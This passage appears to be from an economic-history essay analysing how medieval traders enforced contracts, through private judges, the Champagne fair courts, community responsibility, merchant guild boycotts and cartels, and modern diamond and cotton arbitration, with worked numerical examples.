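The most demanding example in the paper sets Q = 1/3, C = 3, α = 7 and δ = 0.9. It also assumes that half the value of any payment disappears in the transfer, so f(J) = 2J. A clean record is then worth 2/3 × 9 = 6. Cheating brings in 7 − 1 = 6 more than honesty. An appeal costs 3, so the award must be at least 3, which costs the cheat 6. The arrangement just works, with an award of 3 that costs the payer 6. (The paper calls the 6 the judgment, but an award of 6 would cost the cheat 12, and he would refuse to pay it.)

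If δ falls to 0.89, a clean record is worth only about 5.4, and no award is both large enough to deter a cheat and small enough that he would pay it. Even when δ is high enough for the award of 3 to deter fraud, the award doesn't make good the victim's loss. Under the paper's assumptions, he has lost more than 5, and the award only covers what he spent on the appeal.

In the model this never matters, because nobody cheats while the condition holds. Traders pay only for enquiries. A trader needs to know only whether any award against his partner is still unpaid, not the partner's history. Almendares (2025), in *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, regards how little information traders need as the original paper's main result.

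The condition doesn't specify which real trades would satisfy it. The economist Oliver Williamson made this complaint in 1991, and Masten and Prüfer (2013) repeat it in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* as a criticism of much of the writing on institutions. A model that works for some values of Q, C, α and δ can't explain why merchants used a judge in one century and not in another.

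### A judge who takes money

So far the judge has been honest. Milgrom and colleagues next let him extort money from a trader with a clean record, by threatening to report an unpaid award that doesn't exist. Suppose traders expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand every time, for everything he could make from the deal. Once a trader has paid, his good name is worth nothing to him, so he may as well cheat his partner and ignore the award. Paying a bribe B therefore brings him α − Q − B now and nothing afterwards. If he refuses, he misses one trade but earns 1 − Q in every later round. He turns down even the smallest demand if

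α ≤ Q + (1−Q)δ/(1−δ).

The judge then gains nothing by asking and loses the fee for an enquiry. But this condition is stricter than the earlier one, which allowed α to be as high as 1 + (1−Q)δ/(1−δ). None of the paper's three numerical examples satisfies the stricter condition.

| Q | C | α | Payer's cost f(J) | δ with an honest judge | Highest α that resists extortion at that δ | δ needed to resist extortion |
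|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.80 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0.90 | 6.33 | 0.91 |

If δ falls short of these increases, small as they look, extortion by the judge would lead honest traders to cheat. In the last example, at δ = 0.9, a trader would pay a bribe of up to 0.67 and then cheat his partner.

Bribes from actual cheats are a worse problem. Milgrom and colleagues say that stopping the judge from taking money to hide a trader's bad record seems to be the hardest task, and they do not solve it. In the last example, such a trader could make 6.67 on his next deal by cheating and ignoring the new award, and he could offer the judge part of that. The judge earns at most 0.67 from the two traders' enquiries. If the victim never consults him again, he loses at most 1/3 a round, which is worth 3 today at δ = 0.9. A bribe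 of 4 would therefore be enough, unless the victim can warn other traders.

The victim may not even know there is anything to warn other traders about, because an honest judge would also have reported a clean record for someone about to cheat for the first time. Dixit's model of Peppe, the Sicilian go-between, has the same problem. Milgrom and colleagues suggest that traders might find it easier to gossip about a judge who stayed in one place, but their model leaves gossip out because long-distance traders supposedly lacked it.

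### Who judged at the fairs

The 1990 paper claims that many features of the model match the fairs. Merchants there did not have to enquire about each partner, but the authorities controlled entry, so a merchant could presume that anyone inside was in good standing. The paper puts less emphasis on the judge being *private* than many of its readers have. According to the paper, the judge might be a local official, and the local lord might appoint him. Its central historical claim is that no state could enforce the merchants' contracts.

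In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (2011), Edwards and Ogilvie reject that claim. They find that the counts, the towns and the church ran courts, and write that "there were no private judges".

The counts of Champagne had four levels of courts. From the 1170s they also appointed fair-wardens, who were holding court throughout each fair by the 1220s at the latest. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Their court was part of the ordinary legal system, and in 1296 the city of Milan appealed one of their decisions to the high court in Paris.

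Merchants who preferred another judge could often find one nearby. A charter of 1252 allowed foreigners at Provins to take a case to the mayor, whose wooden lodge stood next to the lodge of the count's officer. For the first seven days of the autumn fair there, a priory had sole jurisdiction over the town. Its court was popular for its quick judgments and low fees, and usually sat until midnight on the last night. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that this competition gave the courts a reason to treat foreigners fairly, and their best evidence is that foreigners chose to use these courts.

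The counts also used their power to back private loans. In 1221 the countess of Flanders and Hainaut borrowed a large sum at the fairs. As a condition of the loan, the count of Champagne agreed to ban Flemish and Hainaut merchants from his fairs if she failed to repay. A lender could hardly have sued a countess, but her merchants sold their cloth in Champagne, so the count could hurt her by shutting them out, even though the debt was not theirs. A few years later, merchants from Siena refused to lend 3,000 livres to an abbey until the count guaranteed the loan.

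The counts did this because the fairs made them rich. When a French nobleman robbed some moneychangers on their way to Provins in 1148, Count Thibault II demanded compensation and wrote that such an injury threatened "the ruin of my fairs". His income depended on merchants' willingness to come back, just as the enforcer's does in the loan game.

### The law merchant

The 1990 paper also relied on a broader account of medieval trade, in which a body of rules called the law merchant, or *lex mercatoria*, governed most commercial transactions in Europe by the end of the eleventh century. Merchants had supposedly made these rules themselves and served as the judges who applied them, in much the same way everywhere.

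*The Medieval Law Merchant* (Kadens 2015) compares this story to the idea of feudalism, another label that later lawyers put on a varied past. The phrase *lex mercatoria* first appears in the late thirteenth century, and only in England. There it meant special procedures in certain courts, which local people could use as well as merchants. In 1473 an English chancellor claimed that the law merchant was universal. The merchant Gerard Malynes popularised the idea in a manual of 1622, when English courts were competing for commercial cases.

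The details of sea law, the usual example of a custom that all merchants shared, varied from port to port. In many places, merchants owed freight on cargo saved from a sunken ship. The law of Lübeck contained two rules for the amount, the statutes of the Hanseatic towns had a third, and the court in Danzig ruled inconsistently. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, concludes that archival research has produced "virtually no evidence" of universal customary law. He traces the modern idea of such a law largely to two English-language writers, William Mitchell and Clive Schmitthoff, who drew on different sources and meant different things by it.

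Some merchants did have judges of their own. Kadens describes guilds in Flemish towns that forbade their members to use the courts at English fairs and sent them instead to a judge the guild had elected. But this judge heard disputes among guild members, and Kadens takes his existence as a sign that traders preferred their own local law.

The criticism does not affect the mathematics. The private judge needs traders who agree on what counts as cheating in their deal, and a local rule would work as well as a universal one. The criticism is more damaging to the paper's claim about the fairs, because the merchant-run system the model was meant to explain does not seem to have existed there.

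### Why a debtor who had gone home would pay

A court in Provins could jail a debtor only while he was in Champagne, so public courts alone do not fully answer the 1990 paper's question. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that the profits to be made at the fairs gave debtors who left a reason to pay. A merchant who defaulted could escape the courts only by staying away for good, and no other market in Europe was as profitable. He would therefore pay if his future trade at the fairs was worth more than the debt.

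This is close to the left-hand side of the model's condition, which also compares the cost of paying with the value of future trade. But it does not need the judge's record or the merchants' boycott. If a defaulter came back, his creditor could have him arrested even if other traders knew nothing about him. Greif makes a similar objection to the private judge in the chapter *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*. If, as the 1990 paper itself says, the authorities could recognise a cheat and imprison him, he would have stayed away for fear of prison, not of a boycott.

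His other objections apply to both explanations. Forged papers were common and documents carried no portraits, so a cheat could return under a new name. Merchants throughout Europe used agents, so a cheat could also stay at home and send one. A trader on his last journey had no future business to lose. Under either explanation, nothing would stop a local peasant from coming to the fair once, borrowing money and disappearing.

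How serious these problems were depends on how well the merchants knew each other. Kadens cites a document of 1277, ostensibly signed by all the merchants of Ypres who attended the fairs. It has only eleven names, although Ypres was one of the leading cloth towns of Flanders. If other towns sent similar numbers, the great merchants were very different from the endless series of strangers in the model, and ordinary gossip may have exposed many of the frauds that worry Greif. Edwards and Ogilvie also think such informal pressure probably existed, but they don't estimate how much it mattered.

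### Making a town answer for its merchants

Greif's own explanation is what he calls the community responsibility system. He argued in *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange* (2002) that it supported trade between strangers across late medieval Europe. If a merchant from one town defaulted on a merchant from another, the court in the victim's town held every merchant from the defaulter's town liable. It seized the goods of any within reach and kept them until the defaulter's town paid.

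The loan game shows why this could work. Suppose B is one of twenty merchants from his town who borrow from A's town each round, and each makes 30 when he repays. If B keeps the 120 he owes, his town can either pay A and recover the money from him or lose a trade worth 600 a round to its merchants. The town makes B pay, even if he is about to retire, because its younger merchants will still want to borrow next year. A threat aimed only at B would fail in his last round. A also doesn't need to know B's past, as long as she can establish who he is and where he comes from.

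A's town must prefer trade to plunder as well. Its lenders make 20 on each loan, or 400 a round, and at δ = 0.9 their future profits are worth 3,600. If the twenty borrowers each hold goods worth 150, seizing everything would bring in 3,000 once, so the town holds back, though not by a wide margin. In Greif's version the courts count only the profits of living members, so future trade is worth less than it is here.

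Greif assumes that both courts favour their own people and treat outsiders fairly only because their own merchants would otherwise suffer. The two courts can honestly disagree about what happened, and in his model this leads to a period of seizures and halted trade before business resumes. Without that disruption, the victim's town would have an incentive to invent defaults, and the debtor's town to deny them.

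There is good evidence for such a system in Italy and England. Of 44 surviving commercial treaties that Florence made up to 1300, 33 refer to it. Florence also had at least 36 disputes, confiscations or stoppages of trade between 1280 and 1298. As early as 1155, university students in Bologna asked for protection from seizure over their countrymen's debts. By 1256, about 65 percent of England's urban population lived in towns whose charters provided for such seizures.

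Greif also places the system at the fairs of Champagne where, he notes, merchants often lodged with others from their own town and had consuls with authority over them. Regulations of 1260 allowed the fair authorities to ban a defaulter, and to extend the ban to his compatriots if the courts at home did not make him pay. According to Greif, the king of France later gave jurisdiction to royal officers, concluded that trade had suffered, and restored the earlier arrangement in 1326.

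Edwards and Ogilvie accept that the bans happened but deny that merchant communities had anything to do with them. The count's wardens imposed the bans after sending at least three letters to the foreign authorities, and the bans could be appealed. Italian and Provençal merchants had consuls at the fairs from 1245 at the earliest, and no other merchants, including the Flemish, ever had them. The dates are a more serious problem for Greif. The fairs dominated European trade from about 1180, but there is no record of a ban over an ordinary merchant's debt before about 1260. Two earlier cases concern the countess's loan and the robbery of some Italian travellers.

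The bans were also slow to work, and they could be evaded or bought off. The authorities in London put off the wardens for seven years over one debt, and those in Florence once replied that they were too busy to deal with another. Merchants from Cahors came to the fairs in 1264 despite a ban. In 1302 the bishop of Paris paid some firms from Piacenza a modest sum to call off a ban against his subjects. Schelling's house seller does much the same when he pays to have the buyer's bet cancelled.

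The dating makes it unlikely that community responsibility explains the rise of the fairs, although historians know so little about how the early courts worked that the lack of evidence from before 1260 is not conclusive. Whether the bans were public or communal seems less important. In 1299 or 1300 the wardens wanted the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine who owed 1,600 livres. When the mayor refused, they threatened the merchants of London but not those of Florence. Edwards and Ogilvie take this as proof that a ban punished a court and not a community. But the wardens were trying to pressure a court by threatening the merchants it served, which is how Greif's system works regardless of who orders the ban.

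### How the fairs ended

The combined tax yield of five of the six fairs rose from 5,800 livres in about 1275 to 8,383 in 1296, then fell to 3,320 in 1298–9 and 1,760 in about 1310. New taxes in the early 1290s may partly explain the 1296 figure, but they cannot account for the fall to less than a third of the 1275 level. The tax figures suggest that the fairs were still important goods markets in the 1260s and 1270s, as do records from Genoa and Marseilles, which show the trade in goods growing after 1250. Kadens instead follows an older view that the fairs had already lost much of that importance by then.

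Edwards and Ogilvie blame the French crown. Champagne passed to Philip IV when he became king in 1285, and he treated the fairs as a source of quick money. In 1291 he arrested the Italian merchants in his territory and released them in return for large payments. On 2 January 1297, as he went to war with Flanders, his officers arrested all the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods for the royal treasury. The seizure left some Flemings unable to pay their debts, and they received a fair-ban for defaulting. In 1303 Philip prohibited the export of wool and cloth, which took away much of what the Italians came to buy.

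Other explanations account for the fairs' collapse less well. Sea routes from Italy to Flanders opened in this period, but shipping goods by sea cost more than carrying them overland. Italy's own cloth industry became a serious rival only in the 1320s. War across Europe later made recovery impossible, but it spread too late to have caused a collapse that began in the 1290s. The Flemish were hard to replace, since their cloth made up 40 percent by value of what one firm from Siena bought at the fairs in 1294.

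The fairs are thus a clear case of capture by Philip, the ruler whose officers ran the courts. The fear of losing future income should have restrained him. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a yearly yield of 8,383 livres is worth about 75,000. But the seizures of 1297 cost Ypres alone an estimated 26,000 livres, so there was a great deal to take at once, and a king at war may have cared little about tolls ten years away. The counts had depended on the fairs for their wealth and position, while Philip had a whole kingdom to tax and a war to win. Merchants who trusted the courts because they had been fair for a century had no protection when control passed from the counts to him.

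### Adding a judge or a ledger

Adding a court may weaken a community's ability to police itself. Masten and Prüfer model traders who can rely on gossip, courts or both. Courts can punish more heavily, while neighbours are better at telling whether somebody cheated, so the two support different kinds of trade. But once a court is available, some people will deal with a known cheat because the court protects them. The cheat then loses less business, so gossip becomes a weaker threat. If this carries over to software agents, a new enforcer could make honest dealing less common in the trades it doesn't cover.

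The private judge might be easier to build now than in 1200. Almendares compares him with a blockchain, a shared digital record that is hard to falsify. A blockchain can show a trader's entire history, which is far more information than the model requires and which Almendares calls "overkill". But it doesn't provide anyone to decide whether a trader cheated. Adding a central judge would solve that, but it fits badly with systems designed to avoid central control.

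A ledger also doesn't stop Greif's merchant from escaping his record by taking a new name. As in the loan game, a new name would have to cost a cheat at least as much as he gains by cheating. In the example with α = 7, he gains 6, which is also what the award was supposed to cost him.

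## Merchant guilds as enforcers and as cartels

Philip IV could rob the merchants at his fairs because he controlled the officers who should have protected them. Foreign merchants faced similar risks across medieval Europe. In about 1241, in the English port of Boston, a Flemish merchant accused a local trader of not repaying a loan. In response, English merchants beat the Flemings, put six of them in the stocks and carried off their silver cups. A ruler who wanted foreign trade had good reason to promise merchants protection, but once they had come, he could save money by not providing it, or take their goods himself.

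*Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) argues that merchant guilds solved this commitment problem. A merchant guild was an association of traders, usually from one town, and some had branches abroad. If a ruler harmed one member, the guild could order all its members to stop trading with him. Ogilvie, who with Edwards disputed Greif's accounts of the Maghribis and of Champagne, thinks guilds mainly used their power over traders to keep prices up and competitors out.

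### Why the victims' own boycott fails

Greif's later chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, sets out the model. The value of a city's trade rises with the number of merchants until the market is full. The ruler takes a share τ of that value in tax and spends a share c on protecting the merchants. He can cheat some of them by taxing them without protecting them, which saves him the cost of their protection.

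Suppose *x* merchants bring trade worth 200*x* − *x*² a year. Trade peaks at 10,000 with 100 merchants. If the ruler taxes trade at 10 percent and spends 7.5 percent of its value on protection, he clears 250 a year at that peak. If his discount factor is 0.8, a yearly income starting next year is worth four times its annual amount today.

If the ruler leaves one merchant unprotected, he saves 7.5. The victim never returns, but the other 99 still bring trade worth 9,999, so he loses only 0.025 a year, or 0.1 in present value, and does better by cheating. In a smaller market he would protect them all, because each merchant matters more to him. With 40 merchants, he would save 12 by cheating one and lose 12.1. If only the victims stay away, at most 40 merchants can trade safely.

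Word of mouth does not solve the problem in the model. Even if each theft drives away several times as many merchants as the ruler cheated, he still gains by cheating a few, provided that merchants are numerous and small enough. In the example, a victim would have to take eight friends with him to deter the ruler. If the same trade were split among 1,000 merchants, the victim would have to take 27. But 28 merchants are less than 3 percent of the total, and people from one town might have organized a boycott of that size without a formal guild.

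The need for a guild also depends on how patient the ruler is and how he gains by cheating. At δ = 0.9, the victims' own boycotts would protect 80 merchants, whose trade is worth 96 percent of the maximum. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, point out that the ruler in the model saves the average cost of protection when he abandons a merchant. If he saved only the added cost of protecting that merchant's trade, he would save 0.075 in the example, not 7.5, and the victim's boycott would deter him. The original result does hold for a ruler who seizes goods, as the ruler of Tabriz in Persia did from many Genoese in 1340.

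### Getting everyone to stay away

A guild can threaten the ruler with the loss of all his trade. This threat can keep him honest even when trade is at its most valuable, if

c ≤ δ(τ−c)/(1−δ).

The left-hand side is what he saves, per unit of trade, by protecting nobody for a year. The right-hand side is today's value of the net tax he would lose in every later year. In the example, 0.075 is less than 0.1, so he would save 750 but lose 1,000. The same boycott would not deter him from seizing all the merchants' goods at once, which could bring him as much as 10,000.

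The threat works only if merchants obey the guild, and they can make money by disobeying. Merchants are scarce during a boycott, so the ruler has more reason to treat each one well. In the example, 40 merchants could break the boycott and trade safely. The ruler would still clear 160 a year, and the boycott would cost him 360 in present value instead of 1,000. Cheating half the merchants would save him 375, which is more than the boycott would cost him, although even a partial boycott would deter him from cheating a handful.

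Greif and colleagues therefore think a guild needed the power to punish its own members. Under Flemish rules of 1240, a merchant who ignored a ban could no longer trade, lodge or eat with the others. In 1343, while Genoa was boycotting Tabriz, a sick Genoese merchant went home through the city, and his father had to justify the route to Genoa's board of overseas trade. The board acquitted the son because he had carried no merchandise.

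Expulsion hurts a merchant only if membership is worth something. English guilds often had a monopoly over retail trade in their own town and paid no tolls there. Greif and colleagues describe the profits from such privileges as a bond, which a member forfeits if he breaks a boycott. The bond works like the deposit in the loan game, except that the merchant's customers pay for it, through higher prices, rather than the merchant himself.

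The model treats the guild as an automaton that announces a boycott when it detects cheating, so it cannot show whether a ruler might buy off the guild's leaders. Greif's chapter leaves the leaders' private interests to future research.

### The German boycotts of Bruges

The main historical example is the German Hanse, a league that eventually linked some 200 northern towns. Its merchants in Bruges had an office called a Kontor, which any German merchant who came to the city could join. In 1280, after repeated abuses, they moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg, along with most of the other foreign merchants. Bruges reached an agreement with them two years later. According to Greif's chapter, the city then went back to mistreating the Germans while respecting the better-organised Italians and Spaniards, because the Kontor had no power over merchants who were still in Germany.

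In 1284 the Hanse expelled Bremen for refusing to join a blockade of Norway. Greif and colleagues regard the expulsion as a milestone. The Germans left Bruges again in 1307, this time without the other foreigners. Bruges settled within two years and kept to the agreement, and Flemish trade flourished for the next fifty years. When another boycott began in 1358, the Hanse threatened any town or merchant who disobeyed with permanent exclusion. Bruges tried to tempt Cologne with trading privileges, but Cologne refused, and in 1360 Bruges gave in.

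Von der Fehr and Harbord (2018), in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, doubt that the threat of expulsion made the Hanse's boycotts work. Bremen traded successfully outside the Hanse for 74 years before it applied to return. They know of no other town that the Hanse expelled for refusing to join a boycott. In 1388 the Prussian towns stayed out of a boycott of Flanders, and the Hanse deliberately let them remain members. The boycott of 1280, four years before Bremen's expulsion, seems to have worked about as well as the later ones. This does not rule out Greif's account, since a threat that works is rarely carried out, but the Prussian towns were evidently not afraid of expulsion.

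Dessí and Ogilvie (2004), in *Social Capital and Collusion*, find that merchants from inside and outside the Hanse evaded even its 1358 boycott of Flanders by smuggling goods. The Flemish rulers later gave extensive privileges to Kampen and Nuremberg, the chief boycott-breakers. Rival guilds could also weaken a boycott by continuing to trade. Most international trading centres had at least half a dozen foreign guilds, and Cyprus had seven by the 1320s. When the Pisans boycotted Sicily in 1137 over confiscated goods, the Genoese and Venetians kept trading there. Dessí and Ogilvie accept, though, that a partial boycott by a large guild could do harm, and that Flanders suffered from the 1358 boycott.

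They also see the quarrel differently. Bruges had a powerful merchant guild, which made foreigners trade through its members. The settlement that ended the boycott of 1280 gave the Germans the right to deal directly with other foreigners. If the Germans had boycotted Bruges to win that right, they were opposing another cartel as much as a ruler who broke his word.

The Hanse's enforcement was partly public. By 1358 an assembly of German towns was giving the Kontor its orders. Other guilds abroad relied on their home governments too. When the ruler of Ceuta in North Africa seized Genoese goods in 1231, Genoa sent its fleet. In *Institutions and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective*, Ogilvie and Carus (2014) argue more generally that private-order institutions have not historically replaced public-order ones.

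### Why a ruler might sell a monopoly

Greif and colleagues ask why powerful rulers would help foreign merchants form guilds if guilds were only cartels. Dessí and Ogilvie answer that the guilds paid the rulers. In their model, a ruler wants to tax trade but can't tell a good year from a bad one. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and trade can yield 100 in tax in a good year and 60 in a bad one. A tax collector who knows which kind of year it is can always report a bad one and keep the extra 40 in good years, so the ruler gets 60 every year.

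A guild can pay the ruler 20 in advance and another 60 at the end of the year. He then receives 80 every year, which is the most the trade can yield on average. The tax collector is too poor to pay in advance, but merchants can pool their capital. In return for the payments, the ruler lets the guild exclude other traders, because it could not earn the money back if it had to compete. At first the ruler takes the whole gain, but once the guild has weakened its competitors and become hard to replace, it can bargain for a share.

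The model explains why rulers liked guilds, but it explains the harm guilds did less well. In the model, a monopoly guild sells half as much as untaxed, competing merchants would, but a tax set to raise as much revenue as possible reduces sales by the same amount. The argument that guilds made things worse therefore has to rest on historical evidence.

Dessí and Ogilvie derive thirteen predictions from the model and support them with cases from other historians' work, from Constantinople to Norway. They find that most merchant guilds were local bodies whose members did not need protection abroad. In Goslar in 1290, the merchant guild charged new members 8 marks, while the richer craft guilds charged 3. In the Austrian town of Laufen in 1267, 27 citizens from 17 extended families had a monopoly over shipping on the river Salzach. The merchant guilds of Barcelona, Majorca and Perpignan admitted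 only people who were Christian by birth and approved by two-thirds of the guild's council.

Guilds abroad behaved similarly. In 1283, the Venetian guild in Acre, on the coast of Palestine, made its members pool their money and buy cotton jointly so that they would not bid up the price. The Germans in Novgorod limited how much each merchant could sell. Guilds also gave foreign rulers money or armed men in return for privileges. In 1257, merchants from Ancona gained trading rights and lower taxes in Acre by supplying 50 armed men to defend it. Edward III of England let the Hanse collect his customs revenue from 1340 to 1343 in exchange for war loans.

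Some guilds made trade more dangerous. The Venetian and Genoese guilds fought each other in Acre in 1256–7. In 1327 the local spice traders' association in Alexandria, angry at European guilds' privileges, stirred up a riot against Venetian merchants, and several people died.

These cases show that restrictive guilds existed across Europe and the Levant, but not how common each practice was, because Dessí and Ogilvie did not draw a sample of guilds. They also mention two exceptions. Novgorod's own merchants probably had no guild, and they could not force the Germans to trade through local brokers as other towns did. Venice had no local merchant guild either, but it kept foreigners out of many branches of trade by restricting citizenship, so a town could have a cartel without a guild.

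### Protection without the monopoly

In the 1994 account, a guild's monopoly at home helps keep its members from breaking its boycotts abroad. Von der Fehr and Harbord argue that a guild could do this without a monopoly by announcing that its members will stay away until the ruler has compensated the people he cheated. Once he pays, trade resumes in full.

Suppose the ruler in the example has cheated ten merchants and saved 75. The guild demands 94 next year, which is worth 75 today, and 40 members offer to break the boycott. If he treats the 40 honestly from now on and never settles with the guild, his income is worth 800. If he instead takes 640 in tax from them this year, leaves them unprotected, pays the compensation and gets his full trade back, the total is worth 1,565. He would therefore cheat them. The members can foresee this, so they stay at home, and the guild never has to punish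 anyone.

Guilds did ask for compensation. Von der Fehr and Harbord reproduce a list of ten payments from Bruges to German merchants between 1360 and 1498, ranging from 107 to 18,000 Flemish pounds. But the rest of the theory fits the record less well. In the model, merchants don't break a boycott because they expect the ruler to cheat them, but the merchants of Kampen and Nuremberg did break boycotts and earned a reward. Compensation also did not always restore trust. In 1344 the ruler of Tabriz promised to repay the Genoese and treat them well, and Genoa lifted its boycott. The merchants who returned lost goods worth 200,000 lire to robbers, and many of them died.

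Even if compensation replaces the monopoly at home, the guild must still limit its membership, because if it protected everybody, merchants would keep coming after the market was full. It must therefore call a boycott only when a ruler harms a member. Existing members gain by keeping the guild small. In the example, a merchant's income is proportional to 200 − *x*, so each member of a guild of 40 earns 60 percent more than each member of a guild of 100. The guild can't go below 40, because the ruler could then deal safely with outsiders. But 40 is also the number who could have traded without a guild. A guild that maximised its members' individual profits would therefore add nothing to trade, even though it solved the commitment problem perfectly.

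Von der Fehr and Harbord suggest a solution in which the guild agrees to admit more merchants and the ruler lowers their taxes in return. This might explain why guilds so often obtained tax cuts along with promises of safety. It would also make Greif and Ogilvie both partly right, since the guild would expand trade but require tax cuts in return.

### What would tell the two accounts apart

The volume of trade is a better test of the two theories than rulers' enthusiasm for foreign guilds, which both theories predict. Protection should increase trade, while a cartel should reduce it. Greif reports that Genoa's trade with North Africa never exceeded 500 lire a year before 1160. It more than doubled, to 1,057 lire, after a treaty of 1161 that guaranteed the merchants' safety and cut customs duty only slightly. This is good evidence that safety mattered but weak evidence that guilds provided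 it, since Greif thinks the ruler kept the treaty because he and Genoa were political allies.

It would be better to compare merchants with and without guilds who held the same promise of safety from the same ruler. Dessí and Ogilvie find no evidence that rulers' promises to guilds improved overall security more than their promises to individual merchants did. But nobody seems to have counted robberies in each group, so their finding is not evidence that guilds made no difference. It would also help to compare prices in a single town before and after a guild gained its rights.

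Admission rules are another way to test whether guilds were enforcers or cartels, because a guild that exists to threaten rulers should admit every merchant whose absence would hurt those rulers, while a cartel should turn some of those merchants away. Greif and colleagues say that entry was open, and point to the Kontors and to English guilds that admitted people from other towns for a fee. Dessí and Ogilvie say that guilds severely restricted entry. The two sides may partly be describing different periods, because many guilds that began with loose membership restricted entry as their privileges became more valuable. Greif accepts that the later Hanse crushed other groups of traders regardless of which was more efficient.

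According to von der Fehr and Harbord, Ogilvie (2011) points out that guilds used boycotts only to extend their own members' privileges, including their security, and never to make commerce safer in general. Greif's model does not require guilds to care about anyone else. But a ruler who learns to respect one guild's members can go on robbing everyone who has no guild, so trade as a whole may benefit much less than members do.

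### Honest to its members

The guild is an enforcer captured by its own members, and to insiders this does not look like corruption. The leaders may report every theft truthfully, call boycotts fairly and take no bribes. When they pay a ruler to exclude competitors, they are serving the merchants who chose them. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014) describes the result for occupational guilds as two powerful groups "capturing a larger slice of the economic pie" at everyone else's expense.

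The fear of losing fees kept the enforcer in the loan game honest, but it does not protect outsiders from a guild. The guild's members have no reason to stop paying, and the craftsmen, women, Jews and foreigners whom many guilds turned away had no fees to withhold. Giving more members a say in decisions would not necessarily help outsiders either. *Thinking Carefully About Inclusiveness* (Ogilvie, 2020) uses guilds to argue that the share of people who take part in running an institution should be distinguished from how inclusive the institution is towards society. The same distinction would apply to AI agents that set up their own enforcer, since it could satisfy all of them while raising prices for people.

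Outsiders have more protection if they can form a guild of their own. In von der Fehr and Harbord's model, a rival guild can offer to replace the original one during a boycott, so the original has to admit as many merchants as the ruler wants (all 100 in the example). Rulers in Constantinople and Cyprus encouraged more foreign guilds to form, partly to weaken the existing ones. But a ruler with several guilds to choose from has less to fear from any one of them, as the Pisans found in Sicily.

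## Arbitration in the diamond and cotton trades

Two modern trades have something close to the private judge of the Champagne model, though historians have not found such a judge in Champagne itself. New York's diamond dealers and America's cotton merchants take their disputes to tribunals run by their own associations, which tell other traders who has refused to pay. Lisa Bernstein describes the diamond dealers in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) and the cotton merchants in *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (2001). Her evidence comes from the associations' rules, interviews with traders and, for cotton, decades of case files.

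### An unpaid diamond

Suppose one dealer sells another a stone for $100,000, payable in sixty days. They shake hands and say *mazel u'broche* (luck and blessing), which makes the deal binding under the rules of the New York Diamond Dealers Club. The buyer takes the stone but doesn't pay when the money is due.

Both men had to satisfy the club before they could join. At the time of the 1992 study, an applicant needed two years' experience in the trade. The club posted his photograph for ten days so members could object, then kept him on probation for two years. He paid $5,000 and agreed to bring any diamond dispute with another member to the club's arbitrators. If he went to court instead, the club would fine or expel him, and the court would refuse to hear the case.

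The seller first complains to the club's elected Floor Committee. If nobody disputes the facts, the committee can fine the buyer up to $1,000 and shut him out of the trading hall for up to twenty days. If the buyer says the seller hid a flaw in the stone, which can be done with lasers and chemicals, the two must try to settle with the help of a conciliation panel. If they can't settle, the case goes to arbitrators, who are also dealers and serve two-year terms. They have ten days after the hearing to decide, and they give no reasons. The loser can appeal to five other arbitrators if he deposits the full amount of the award.

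The arbitrators can award any sum they think right, including punitive damages. When one dealer accused another of stealing a stone and then remembered where he had put it, the arbitrators ordered the accuser to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

If the loser pays promptly, the club keeps the matter secret. If he has not paid within ten working days, it hangs his photograph in the club room and informs the other diamond trading clubs, called bourses. The world federation had twenty bourses in 1992, and each had to enforce the others' awards as far as local law allowed. The club can also suspend or expel him. About 80 percent of the rough diamonds that entered the United States passed through a member's hands, so an expelled dealer would struggle to find stones. If he went bankrupt, the club still insisted that he repay his diamond debts in full, even those a court had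 forgiven.

### A cotton contract when the price rises

Suppose a cotton merchant agrees to sell a mill 1,000 bales of 500 pounds each at 70 cents a pound. By the delivery date the price is 80 cents, and he could make an extra $50,000 by selling to somebody else.

Most disputes between merchants and mills go to a Board of Appeals with two arbitrators, one appointed by the merchants' national association and one by the mills'. They work from documents with the parties' names removed. If they disagree, they can appoint a third arbitrator, but this was not needed in any of the 28 cases the board heard from 1975 to 1996. Merchants in dispute with each other often use the Memphis Cotton Exchange, whose directors choose seven arbitrators each year to hear witnesses and decide cases.

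Under the trade rules, the merchant owes the mill the difference between the contract price and the market price, plus half a cent a pound. In this example he owes $52,500, slightly more than he gains by breaking the contract. As in the model of the private judge, the award removes the gain from cheating but doesn't cover the victim's whole loss. If the mill's looms stood idle because it had no cotton, the mill bears that loss itself. One buyer claimed $158,500 for such losses and received none of it.

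To join a regional association, a merchant had to find members to sponsor him and disclose any past bankruptcy. If he refused to pay an arbitration award, the association could expel him. It announced the expulsion to its members, and the national body passed the news to the other regions. Of thirteen mills Bernstein asked, twelve would buy from a merchant who did not belong to an association, but six would not buy from one who had been expelled, and three more were unlikely to. One mill called expulsion "usually a death blow". The mills' association did not expel mills that ignored awards, but merchants soon heard which mills had done so and demanded higher prices or cash before delivery.

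The Memphis exchange could also auction a defaulter's membership and give the proceeds to the party that won the arbitration. The membership then works like the deposit in the loan game. But by 1997 the price of a membership had fallen from about $20,000 to about $2,500, less than a twentieth of the award in the example.

### Why traders avoided the courts

A lawsuit in New York could take up to three years. A dealer waiting for $100,000 might have to stop trading in the meantime, and a court would probably consider his lost profits too speculative to award. The Memphis exchange took 39 days on average to decide a case between 1978 and 1991, and never more than 84. Its arbitrators also knew cotton, which traders long graded by eye and touch, whereas a judge would have had to choose between expert witnesses.

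The two trades valued secrecy for different reasons. A diamond dealer needed credit, and other dealers would hesitate to give it to him while a public lawsuit was pending. The club's secrecy also gave a loser more reason to pay at once, because he could protect his name by doing so. Cotton firms wanted to hide their profit margins and customers, which they would have had to reveal in court to recover their full losses. In arbitration, a mill could claim the difference in price with only three offers showing what the same cotton now cost.

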